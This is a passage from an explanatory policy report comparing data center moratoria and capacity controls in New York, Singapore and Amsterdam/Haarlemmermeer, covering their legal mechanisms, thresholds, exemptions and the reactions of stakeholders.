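In February 2025 Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who had sponsored the 2022 law in the Assembly, introduced a bill to revive the moratorium. The New York State Assembly (2025) referred it to committee. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, the bill would have kept the bar in place until one year after the DEC completed the study, so a delay in the study would have extended the moratorium. The legislature does not appear to have adopted the change, since the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal* still shows the original two-year term.

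### Executive Order 62

Governor Hochul imposed the next halt by executive order. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which included a one-year moratorium on state permits for large data centers. Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) reports that her office called the bill complex and in need of further work. On July 14 she instead signed Executive Order 62, which took effect immediately.

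*Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reported that Governor Hochul did not want progress to come with higher utility bills, depleted water or noise. The moratorium order also cites the queue for grid connections, where data centers had requested nearly 12,000 MW, more than 8,000 MW of it in 2025.

The order covers data centers that use, or can use, 50 MW or more. A data center with that capacity typically has at least 150,000 square feet of floor space, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*. The threshold applies to the combined power of all facilities on one site or on adjoining sites, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a campus into several 40 MW buildings. Two 40 MW data centers in different towns would not be covered. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium*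 (2026) suggests that clients consider whether they can bring a project below the threshold.

For covered projects, the DEC must hold applications for discretionary permits "in abeyance", neither approving nor refusing them. The hold applies to construction and expansion, and to any application that the department had not already found complete. The DEC can also require applicants to disclose in writing whether their project involves a data center, so a developer can't avoid the hold by describing a data center as a warehouse.

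The order does not affect non-discretionary permits, which Davis Polk says include registrations and coverage under existing general permits. A data center might not need a discretionary state permit if it bought electricity from the grid and water from the town, and its backup generators needed only a registration. Kosek and Lee also read the order as not affecting permit renewals for projects under construction, but they advise builders to confirm this with the department.

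The order also does not cover local approvals or some data centers, such as those used mainly for research. A project can go ahead if it already has its state permits or does not need a discretionary one. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press report, therefore overstates the pause by saying that nobody can build a large data center in the state while it lasts.

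It is harder to tell whether the order covers conversions. Gothamist's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* reports that a company called Vulcan had raised nearly $40 million to turn a cryptocurrency mine into a data center. The DEC would not tell reporters whether the order applied, saying only that it had received no new application about the change. Installing new computers in an existing building may not count as "construction" or "expansion". The moratorium that Plattsburgh proposed a month later explicitly covers conversions.

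### When the pause ends

The DEC must hold applications until the Department of Public Service (DPS), which staffs the state's utility regulator, submits a final GEIS on data centers and a statement of its findings. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. DPS must also hold a public hearing and take comments.

Lawyers disagree about whether the study has a deadline. Kosek and Lee write that DPS must finish within 12 months, but call this a target in the next paragraph. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* finds no hard deadline for the review.

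Judging by the mining study, one year is optimistic. The DEC published its draft of that study about 30 months after the mining moratorium began, and 13 of those months fell between the final scope and the draft. At the same pace, a draft on data centers would appear in January 2029. DPS may work faster, since it already had an open proceeding on large electricity users, Case 26-E-0045. Under that proceeding's timetable, DPS must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026, and its staff must publish proposals by February 12, 2027. But those proposals concern grid connections and their cost, which are only part of what the environmental study has to address.

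If DPS finishes its study late, developers' applications will stay on hold for longer under the order. Under the mining law, by contrast, permits became available again before the state had finished its late study. Hochul or a later governor could end the pause sooner by revoking the order.

### Proposals to make data centers pay

Hochul's order also starts work on deciding who should pay for new power lines and generation. It directs DPS to consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers would pay into in advance. They might also have to use less power at peak times, help pay for new clean power, and contribute to an insurance pool.

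The pool would cover the risk of stranded assets, which are lines or power plants built for a customer who cancels or leaves. The power agency behind Plattsburgh's tariff had the same worry about miners in 2018. DPS also had to set up a working group on grid connections within 60 days, to apply the "beneficiary pays" principle to upgrades. No new charge applies yet, because the utility regulator would first have to approve new rates.

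A separate Community Investment Framework is meant to help towns bargain with developers over infrastructure, union labor, local hiring and public services. Towns don't have to use it. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had to complete the framework by mid-September. Its outline suggested a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, according to Greenberg Traurig, or $50 million for the smallest data center the order covers. An AI data center can cost tens of millions of dollars per megawatt including chips, so the suggested payment probably wouldn't deter a developer who wanted the site.

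### The legislature's bill

The bill that Hochul set aside is much broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) sets the moratorium's threshold at a peak demand of 20 MW. It would stop the DEC from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval", and so would cover the registrations that the order leaves out. The bill passed the Senate by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, three days after Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

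The two measures' exemptions also differ, although DLA Piper treats them as similar. The bill exempts research facilities only if a public research institution controls them, so a private laboratory with a 20 MW data center would have to wait. But the bill would let operators modify or renew existing permits, and it would exempt any large data center whose construction had begun by the time the moratorium took effect.

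| | 2022 mining law | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fossil-fuel plants powering proof-of-work mines behind the meter | New or expanded data centers of 50 MW or more | Data centers of 20 MW or more |
| What the DEC must withhold | New air permits, and renewals that would let a mine use more power | Discretionary permits | Approvals of every kind |
| Main exemptions | Mines on grid or renewable power; all other computing | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | Manufacturing; research facilities under public institutions |
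| Earlier projects spared | Applications filed before the law took effect | Applications already found complete | Existing permits; sites already under construction |
| Local permits | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Length of the stop | Two years | Until the study and findings are final | One year |
| Deadline for the study | One year | About one year expected | 18 months |
| Position in early December 2026 | Lapsed in November 2024 | In force | Neither signed nor vetoed |

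Under the bill, the DEC could resume approving projects before finishing its report on data centers, even if it kept to the schedule, because the report would be due six months after the moratorium ended. The 2022 law avoided this flaw by making the mining study due a year before its moratorium ended, but the DEC missed that deadline.

Most of the bill's other requirements are permanent. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before receiving a state permit. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy use, water use and public subsidies, and the developer would pay for the hearing. Large data centers would also have to fund programs for their host communities, such as heat pumps for residents, broadband and water infrastructure.

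The bill would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate rate class, to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. Regulators took a similar approach with miners in 2018, but the bill extends it to gas and water. The New York State Senate text gives utilities until June 1, 2030, to put the new classes fully into effect, so the moratorium could end years before other customers are fully protected from those costs.

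From 2030, existing and new data centers of 5 MW or more would also have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. For a 50 MW site running at full power, the 2030 requirement would be about 146 million kWh of renewable electricity a year.

### Reactions and the position in December 2026

Business opponents of the bill objected mostly to its permanent requirements. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council called them "expansive and unworkable" in a memo quoted in Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to the moratorium, because it would deprive his members of construction work they had been training for.

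The governor's order drops most of the requirements that Pokalsky disliked but keeps the pause that Nadeau opposed. It did not satisfy business either. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reported warnings of harm to the state in Newsday, and Greenberg Traurig thought the order might drive investment elsewhere.

Environmental groups welcomed the order but also wanted the bill. Earthjustice (2026) asked Hochul to sign it and to make sure the pause had no loopholes for developers. It also warned that households could pay for gas plants and other infrastructure built for data centers that never open. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles was encouraged that the pause would last until the state completed its review. Her 2025 bill would have set a similar condition for mining.

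*NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026) reported in late July that legislators were still pressing for the bill after the order. The bill was one of more than 750 the legislature had passed that session, and in September *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it among those still waiting for action. New York's legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them, which leaves time to negotiate changes.

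Dalban reported that Gonzalez was still campaigning for the bill at a rally on December 2. Hochul had not acted on the bill, and the executive order remained in force. DPS did not appear to have published a draft of its study, and nobody appeared to have sued over the order.

If Hochul signs the bill as passed, the two pauses will overlap. Data centers between 20 and 50 MW, which the order does not cover, would face a one-year wait for state permits. Those of 50 MW or more would wait at least that year, and longer if DPS had not finished its study by then.

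## Rationing land and capacity: Singapore

New York needed a statute, and later an executive order, to hold back permits. In 2019, Singapore's government paused new data centers just by telling the industry. It could do this because it owns most of the country's land and leases industrial sites to companies, largely through a state body called JTC, so a data center developer usually needed a lease from the government before it needed regulatory approval.

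The clearest official account of the pause is the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI)'s *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), dated February 1. Louis Chua, an opposition member of Parliament, had asked whether there had been a moratorium, and Chan Chun Sing, who headed MTI, confirmed a "temporary pause". The government had stopped releasing state land for data centers and had stopped their development on existing state land, which would include sites that companies already leased.

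### A pause without a published order

Officials appear to have published no order, end date or definition of a data center when the pause began. They "implicitly imposed" it in private, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium*. The government told the industry about the pause at least 13 months before Chan's answer to Parliament.

The government had no law written for the purpose either. In an October 2026 debate, the opposition MP Dennis Tan said Singapore would now have its first law specifically on data centers' use of electricity and water, according to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). Chan's answer also leaves some doubt about whether the pause covered private land. It mentioned only state land, but the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector, later described a pause in "the growth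 of DCs" generally in *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022).

A developer would have had little basis for challenging the pause in court. Singapore's courts can review the decisions of public bodies, but a company generally has no right to a new lease on somebody else's land, and there was apparently no published rule to strike down. A company that had already leased a site and spent money preparing it would have had a stronger case, though its lease probably limited what it could build. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) mentions no lawsuit in its short history of the pause. That is only weak evidence that nobody sued, but companies that hoped to get land later had a good reason to avoid suing.

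### Electricity, land and climate commitments

Chan's main reason was the industry's rapid growth. In the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with a combined 768 MW of capacity for computing equipment, compared with 12 data centers and 307 MW in the five years before that. The average capacity of each data center had more than doubled, from about 26 MW to 55 MW.

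Data centers accounted for around 7% of Singapore's electricity consumption in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. That share could have risen a good deal without new approvals, because customers can fill an existing building without asking the government. The country had about 1,000 MW of computing capacity in operation in 2021, as the government reported in MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The consultancy AlphaBeta put the average PUE in 2020 at 1.9, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to restart datacentre builds with sustainability focus*. Running all that equipment at full power would therefore take about 16.6 billion kWh a year, roughly a third of what the whole country used in 2020, though data centers rarely run at full power.

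Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas and has little space for wind or solar farms, so higher demand means higher emissions. Officials repeatedly cited the country's climate commitments, including those under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that Singapore's share of the world's carbon emissions was over 200 times its share of the world's land. Any dense city would do badly on that measure, but unlike Singapore, most can get clean power from the countryside around them.

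Land was the other constraint. A 20 MW data center in Singapore has about 40,000 square meters of floor space, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. At that ratio, the 768 MW the government approved in five years would need about 1.5 million square meters of floor space, though less land if builders stack the floors. Keppel, a local operator, was studying whether it could put data centers on floating platforms.

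### Construction during the pause

Existing data centers kept running, and companies could still build those already authorized, according to DCD's *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. This exemption probably allowed a lot of growth. By February 2026, total capacity exceeded 1,400 MW, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament (MDDI, 2026). That was at least 400 MW more than in 2021, but the government had awarded only about 80 MW of new capacity since the pause began. Even if the total includes all 80 MW, more than 300 MW must have come from older approvals, upgrades, or a change in how officials count.

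Companies without an earlier approval had to rent. Data Centre Magazine reported that the pause was pushing up short-term rental rates, which would have hurt tenants but helped operators that already had buildings. This may be one reason the industry publicly objected more to the terms for reopening than to the pause itself.

### The end of the review

The government's review lasted more than two years. On January 11, 2022, Gan Kim Yong, Chan's successor as trade minister, answered another question from Chua. Gan wrote that the review was complete and that Singapore would be "more selective" about which data centers it accepted, but he did not say that the pause was over. DCD's *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions* therefore reported only that Singapore "appears" to have lifted it.

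Computer Weekly later dated the end of the pause to January 2022, and Morgan Lewis dated the first relaxation to July, when the government invited applications. The government called it a "three-year pause" in MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024), which fits July better. July is also the more useful date for developers, who had no new capacity to apply for between January and July.

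### The pilot call

Officials spent the first half of 2022 consulting the industry on terms. They proposed data centers of 10 to 30 MW each, a PUE of 1.3 or less and 10-year leases, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). DCD reported that the winning applicants would share 60 MW. In May 2022, The Business Times reported that operators worried the new standards were not feasible.

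IMDA and the Economic Development Board (EDB) opened the pilot Call for Application on July 20 and closed it on November 21. Under relaxed terms, applicants could now request up to 60 MW in a single application, the agencies were willing to award more than 60 MW in total, and leases would last 30 years. Computer Weekly, citing The Business Times, gave the earlier proposal as 20 years instead of 10, though either would have been short for a building that may stand for decades.

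The PUE limit stayed at 1.3. A data center that just meets it delivers 77 MW to its computers out of every 100 MW it draws, while one at Singapore's 2020 average of 1.9 delivers 53 MW. Applicants had to meet the limit with their computing equipment at full load. The limit is easiest to meet at full load, because a half-empty building uses about as much overhead power for less computing.

IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) sets out three groups of criteria:

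- **Sustainability.** Besides the PUE limit, a project had to earn the top rating, Platinum, in Singapore's Green Mark certification for data centers. The applicant also had to show that its computing equipment was efficient and propose ways to cut emissions, for example with solar panels on the building or hydrogen.
- **Strategic value.** The applicant could explain how the project would strengthen Singapore as a hub for data centers and international connections.
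- **Economic contribution.** The applicant had to state its planned investment and spending, and propose other activities it would bring to Singapore, such as research or product development.

The Green Mark rating and the PUE limit were fixed tests, but most of the other criteria required judgment. IMDA's summary gives no weights, so an applicant could not work out how much research spending would make up for a weaker energy plan.

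Jabez Tan, head of research at the analysis firm Structure Research, told DCD that the criteria seemed to favor companies such as Equinix, Global Switch and Digital Realty, which connect many customers and networks, and that operators building for a few very large customers would find it harder to stand out. He also found the 60 MW limit per application "somewhat perplexing", since one project might use up the pilot's entire capacity. Chris Street, who led the data center business at the property firm JLL, objected that nobody could yet buy hydrogen power at the scale and reliability a data center needs. A sustainability manager at Equinix agreed that hydrogen power was some way from commercially viable.

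The agencies announced the winners on July 14, 2023, in EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre-Call for* (2023). Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance would share about 80 MW, an average of 20 MW each, which was back in the range officials had first proposed. Tan was right about Equinix, but the criteria had not kept out companies that run or serve very large computing operations.

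The winners were slow to build. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, planned to open the first phase of its 20 MW site in 2026. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that Equinix expected to open its own by the end of 2026. Those dates are about three years after the award and seven after the pause began.

### The second call

In May 2024 the government published a Green Data Centre Roadmap, which aimed to add at least 300 MW of capacity in the near term. In October 2025 it set aside about 20 hectares for a low-carbon data center park on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the southwest coast, and the law firm Reed Smith advised operators to start preparing for another call for applications.

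The agencies opened the second call on December 1 and stopped taking registrations of interest on December 5, according to EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre-Call for Application* (2025). Registered companies then had until March 31, 2026, to submit full proposals.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity on offer | 60 MW, with room for more | At least 200 MW |
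| Highest PUE allowed at full load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green power | Applicants proposed their own plans | At least 50% from eligible sources |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW, in July 2023 | 200 MW, in August 2026 |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

The biggest change was the rule on green power. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026) lists the eligible sources as biomethane, low-carbon ammonia, low-carbon hydrogen, new kinds of fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on the building itself. Solar panels alone could not come close to meeting the requirement. A data center with 50 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.25 draws 62.5 MW at full load, so it needs about 31 MW, half of that, from green sources. Panels in Singapore produce roughly 30 watts per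 square meter, averaged over day and night. Supplying 31 MW would take about 100 hectares of panels, five times the area of the Jurong Island park. The winners will have to rely mostly on fuels such as biomethane and hydrogen, though JLL's Street had said four years earlier that hydrogen was unavailable for this purpose.

The agencies received more than 20 proposals and chose four. On August 21, 2026, they provisionally allocated 50 MW to each (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026). All four data centers will be on Jurong Island, and their operators promised to exceed the 50% minimum for green power. The agencies had offered to go above 200 MW for projects with innovative energy sources, but did not.

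All the winners already ran several data centers in Singapore. Digital Realty had three, with a combined 84 MW, so its award will increase its capacity there by about 60%. In 2022, Jabez Tan had named Equinix, Digital Realty and Global Switch as likely to benefit from the criteria. The first two won, but Global Switch did not win in either call.

The agencies wanted proposals that would bring advanced computing for AI to Singapore and did not want to slow AI. Applicants had to show how they would use AI to run their own buildings.

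### A fixed quantity in place of a pause

Before 2019, approvals could rise with demand. Since 2022, the government has decided how much capacity to release and which companies receive it. *EDB and IMDA launch 2nd exercise to expand data-centre capacity* (The Straits Times, 2025) describes the Call for Application as "the primary mechanism" for allocating data center capacity. Dutch authorities also adopted capacity ceilings, but Singapore releases its capacity in rounds, so a developer that has a site and meets every standard must still wait for the next round.

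The pilot closed in November 2022 and the second call opened in December 2025. For a company that missed the pilot, this three-year gap was much like the moratorium, which had lasted about as long. Some operators looked to Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia instead.

Singapore awarded about 280 MW through the two calls, an average of around 40 MW a year since the pause began. In the five years before Chan's answer, the government had approved an average of 154 MW a year, even though part of that period fell within the pause. New approvals have therefore averaged about a quarter of their earlier rate, not counting upgrades to existing buildings. Growth has now been limited for more than seven years, although the moratorium itself lasted about three.

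The government awards this capacity on the merits rather than auctioning it to the highest bidder, so companies compete partly by promising research, investment and clean power. A place is valuable enough to make them promise a lot, because the projects are large. Morgan Lewis gives a construction cost of $14.53 per watt in Singapore, or about $730 million for a 50 MW data center. But these promises are of little use if the government cannot enforce them after awarding the capacity.

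Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, with support from all MPs. Operators with at least 3 MW of computing equipment will need a license from IMDA, which can turn the promises a company made to win capacity into license conditions (MDDI, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, 2026). Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules with the passing*, 2026).

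IMDA may also consider an applicant's "economic or strategic importance" to Singapore when deciding whether to grant a license, and can later suspend or revoke it. This will give the selective approach that Gan announced in 2022 a basis in statute. Because the license requirement depends on a data center's size, the government will no longer have to own the land to apply it. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who presented the bill, described IMDA's new role as "gatekeeper", according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

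Existing data centers will generally not face conditions on clean energy or economic contributions, but they will have to meet PUE limits that IMDA has yet to set. These limits could free more electricity than the government has released through both calls. Data centers running 1,000 MW of computing equipment at full load would need 600 MW less if their PUE fell from 1.9 to 1.3. However, old buildings are hard to improve while customers are using them, and operators asked for enough time to adapt, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). Operators also pointed out that they often do not own the servers in their buildings, and the ministry agreed not to begin with mandatory standards for that equipment.

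In the debate, MPs including Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new requirements would drive investment to other countries in the region. Tan Kiat How answered that clear rules would give businesses certainty, though the government would still be able to adjust the detailed requirements.

The government has not said how much more capacity it will allow. The second call used 200 MW of the roadmap's 300 MW. In September 2026 the MP Poh Li San asked whether the ministry would revise that figure, given the national push to adopt AI. MDDI (2026) replied that it would make room for more capacity "in a measured and sustainable way". EDB and IMDA plan to review the need for a third call 18 to 24 months after the August awards, or between February and August 2028.

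## Suspending building permits while a zoning plan is written: Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

In 2019, most new Dutch data centers were going up in Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, and the two municipalities had almost no legal way to refuse them. Zoning plans there usually classed data centers as causing little nuisance and allowed them as of right in ordinary business zones, according to *Increasing control of data centre locations*, an article by the law firm Stibbe. The grid companies could not refuse them either. Liander, which runs the regional network, and TenneT, which runs the national one, had a legal duty to supply electricity, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported.

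The data center industry had been growing by 10% to 15% a year for seven years, and the municipalities called its demand for power and space "out of control" (DatacenterDynamics, 2020). Data centers used about 18% of the electricity in Haarlemmermeer (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020). Consultants expected the Amsterdam region to need another 2,500 MVA for data centers by 2030. In low buildings, that would take up about 250 hectares, plus land for new substations, which could need 4 to 7 hectares each.

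The local benefits were modest by comparison. The consultants counted 2,400 data center jobs in the region and found that the main benefit, a more digital economy, went to the whole country. Another firm, Stratix, counted 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Haarlemmermeer alone, but its figure seems to include guards, builders and suppliers.

### The preparatory decision

Dutch planning law let a council issue a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*), which declared that it was preparing a new zoning plan and froze development in the meantime. The freeze was meant to stop developers from filling the area under the old rules before officials could write new ones. An American town's interim zoning ordinance works in much the same way.

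Haarlemmermeer's council passed the *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2019) on July 11, 2019, and it took effect the next day for one year across the whole municipality. It required officials to put building applications for data centers on hold. It also banned changes in the use of land and buildings, so a developer could not get around the freeze by converting a warehouse. Nobody could file an objection or an appeal against the decision.

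Amsterdam's council probably passed its own decision the next day, July 12, though published accounts disagree. The national government gives that date, and the council passed at least one other preparatory decision that day, for the area around the Vondelpark (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2019). Haarlemmermeer's notice gives July 11 for both decisions. *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (Dutch Data Center Association, 2020) puts both on June 11, but the municipal records rule out June.

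A preparatory decision lets officials hold permit applications without changing the zoning. If the council publishes a draft plan within a year, officials can keep holding applications until the plan is complete. Otherwise the freeze lapses and the old plan applies again. Haarlemmermeer had a formal draft by June 16, 2020, about four weeks before its year ran out. Amsterdam wrote a policy but no zoning plan, and the law firm Stibbe dates the end of Amsterdam's freeze to July 31, 2020.

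### Projects the freeze did not stop

In Amsterdam, the freeze did not affect projects already under way or pending permits, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019). The city would still consider new projects that fitted the coming policy, for example by supplying waste heat. Developers could build as before in nearby places such as Almere and Diemen, but the neighboring town of Weesp adopted its own freeze in March 2020.

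A developer who applied during the freeze could still get a permit. On December 3, 2019, almost five months after the council's vote, a developer applied to build three data center towers in Amsterdam's port area, with a combined connection of 99 MW. The regional environment agency, which handles such permits for the city, approved them on November 6, 2020, three months after the freeze expired and six weeks before the city adopted its new policy. These dates come from the housing minister's answers to members of parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026).

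The minister did not say whether the agency had held the application until the freeze ended or had made an exception. Either way, the agency judged the towers against the old zoning plan. They were taller than that plan allowed, so the city probably had grounds to refuse them as designed, but it could not have refused a lower building on the same site.

### The trade association's part in the new policy

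The Dutch Data Center Association called the freeze sudden and "rigorous". It argued that operators were already working with the government on efficiency and clean power, and that the decision contradicted the national ambition to make the Netherlands Europe's digital leader. It also thought the freeze conflicted with a plan, agreed between the industry and the national government, to steer growth toward sites within 30 km of Amsterdam. It complained that operators had been offering their waste heat for years and were usually waiting for the government to act. But it admitted that data centers were putting pressure on a grid that was not designed for such concentrations.

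No company could appeal, but both municipalities invited the association to help draft the new policy. The municipalities had hoped to finish by the end of 2019 but did not publish proposals until summer 2020. By then the association had become more favorable, and its director, Stijn Grove, said it was "positive about the growth path in both proposals". He later said that there would in effect be no restraint on the industry's growth, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*.

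### The terms of 2020

Haarlemmermeer's council adopted its policy on October 22, 2020, and Amsterdam's followed on December 17. The table shows the main terms, with the ceilings the two municipalities proposed in the summer of 2020.

| | Amsterdam | Haarlemmermeer |
|---|---|---|
| Designated zones | Port, Schinkelkwartier, Amstel III, Science Park | Polanenpark, Schiphol-Rijk, Schiphol Trade Park, Corneliahoeve |
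| Ceiling on growth to 2030 | 670 MVA | 750 MVA |
| Average growth per year | 67 MVA | 70 MVA |
| Data centers covered | 5 MVA and above | All but very small ones |
| Legal form | Policy only | Policy and a zoning plan |

The yearly figures are averages, so a municipality that exceeded its figure in one year had to stay below it in the next. Amsterdam's PUE limit of 1.2 also applied in Haarlemmermeer. It was stricter than the 1.3 Singapore set two years later, though efficient cooling is easier in the Dutch climate. A site of more than 80 MVA needed its own high-voltage substation. Amsterdam also required a connection at the edge of the plot where a heating company could collect waste heat. Computable (2020) reported that the city wanted tall buildings to save land, with part of the ground floor available for uses such as cafés or business space.

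Haarlemmermeer's final zoning plan sets a ceiling of 550 MVA instead of 750, but the new ceiling excludes projects whose developers had already applied. The two limits are probably nearly the same, with the 750 MVA figure including about 200 MVA of earlier applications.

Grove had a point about the ceilings. Haarlemmermeer expected demand of 660 MVA by 2030 from companies that needed its dense network connections, and a ceiling of 750 MVA would have covered all of it. The municipality was stricter about the kind of data center, turning away hyperscale sites, which can operate elsewhere in the country. It also planned to allow no new data centers after 2030.

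Amsterdam's council had chosen the lowest of its growth options, but 670 MVA was still a large amount. Data centers' contracted capacity in the city rose by only about 90 MW between 2010 and 2024, according to Liander, whose figures may leave out sites connected directly to TenneT's network.

The limits were so generous partly for fear of losing the industry. Haarlemmermeer's officials thought that no other Dutch location could offer comparable connections for at least seven to ten years, and that companies would go abroad if the municipality met none of the demand.

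Because no zoning plan backed Amsterdam's policy, the city could enforce its terms only where it owned the land and could write them into a lease, or where a project broke the existing plan and needed special permission. On private land in a business zone, a data center that complied with the existing plan was as hard to refuse as it had been in 2019.

### The risk of compensation

Haarlemmermeer had a zoning plan but was wary of using it to keep data centers out of particular business parks. Dutch law lets owners claim compensation when a zoning change lowers the value of their property, and some owners would have lost an existing right to build. The municipality commissioned two studies of the risk and kept both secret to protect its financial interests.

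Haarlemmermeer then put the policy into law in two steps. The October 2020 plan set the overall ceiling and the conditions on grid connections, but still let developers build wherever the older plans allowed. The ban outside the designated zones would follow at least three years later. The delay gave owners warning, and under Dutch law, owners who could foresee a restriction but did not use their existing rights in time generally have a weak claim to compensation. A party spokesperson in the council praised this "two-stage rocket" for limiting the compensation risk, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Verslag Raadssessie Datacenterbeleid* (2020).

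The municipality was most concerned about De Liede Noord, a business area outside the four zones. After the vote, the property developer Goodman asked for it to become a fifth zone. The municipal executive signed an agreement with Goodman and put the proposal to the council, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer. The council adopted an addendum to the policy in 2021, apparently to add the fifth zone. Goodman therefore seems to have obtained the right to build there instead of a payment, though it is unclear whether it also received money.

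### National limits on hyperscale sites

The national government used the same instrument on February 16, 2022, during the controversy over Meta's planned data center in Zeewolde. Its preparatory decision barred new hyperscale data centers everywhere except two locations, one in the province of Groningen and one in Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam. A national freeze could last only nine months, so the government issued a second in November 2022 and a third in August 2023. A permanent rule replaced the temporary freezes on January 1, 2024.

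The rule applies only to a data center that passes both thresholds, 10 hectares of built area and 70 MW. The three towers in Amsterdam's port total 99 MW but only 2.2 hectares, so the rule would not stop them even if the developer applied today. Members of parliament suspected that the developer had split one data center into three to avoid the limit. The minister replied that splitting it would make no difference, because the 2.2 hectares included all three towers.

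The area test restricts the low, sprawling sites that caused the controversy, but hardly restricts towers. Haarlemmermeer's planners assumed 10 MVA per hectare for low buildings, so a 100 MW site would reach the 10-hectare limit. The Amsterdam towers have 45 MW per hectare, so a developer could build about 450 MW of them before reaching it. The minister said the double test was deliberate, but promised to examine whether such cases needed further rules.

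### Amsterdam's second freeze

In November 2023, Amsterdam's council adopted another preparatory decision. TenneT had announced the month before that the high-voltage grid in the province of North Holland was full. A draft policy from the same month would have cut the growth allowed up to 2030 from 670 to 350 MVA. This time the city also wrote a zoning plan, which the council adopted on June 12, 2025.

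The final version was stricter than the draft. It bans any new or expanded data center with both more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. Unlike the national rule, it counts the space on every floor, so developers can't avoid the ban by building upward.

Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) describes the new approach as "no, unless". In the four zones, the city will still consider a project if the developer had applied or begun preliminary talks before December 28, 2023. Weesp, which became part of Amsterdam in 2022, has a separate exception. Even these projects need a discretionary permit. The city estimated that they could add 350 MVA, the same as in the draft, but nobody else can apply for a share of it.

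The city's main argument was that limiting data centers would save it from building three substations, which would take up about 21,000 square meters that it wanted for housing and other uses. It did not dispute that data centers mattered to the economy, but it questioned whether protecting that interest was Amsterdam's job or the national government's.

### Formal objections in Amsterdam

The trade association and three operators (Global Switch, Equinix and Switch) filed objections to the draft plan. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025) sets out their arguments and the city's replies.

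The association complained that operators had made investment plans based on the 2020 policy, which the city had agreed with the industry and was now changing without consultation. Officials answered that operators must have known the grid was crowded. They added that no company had come forward with projects beyond those the city already knew about and meant to respect, so few investment plans could have depended on the rest of the 670 MVA.

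Global Switch argued that the plan would take away existing rights and expose the city to compensation claims, and Switch argued that it violated the right to property. The city replied that European human rights law allows governments to regulate land use in the general interest, and that companies had had a fair chance to contest the plan. Several objectors also relied on the EU's Services Directive, which requires restrictions on service businesses to be non-discriminatory, necessary and proportionate. The city added to the plan an explanation of why it thought the restrictions met this test.

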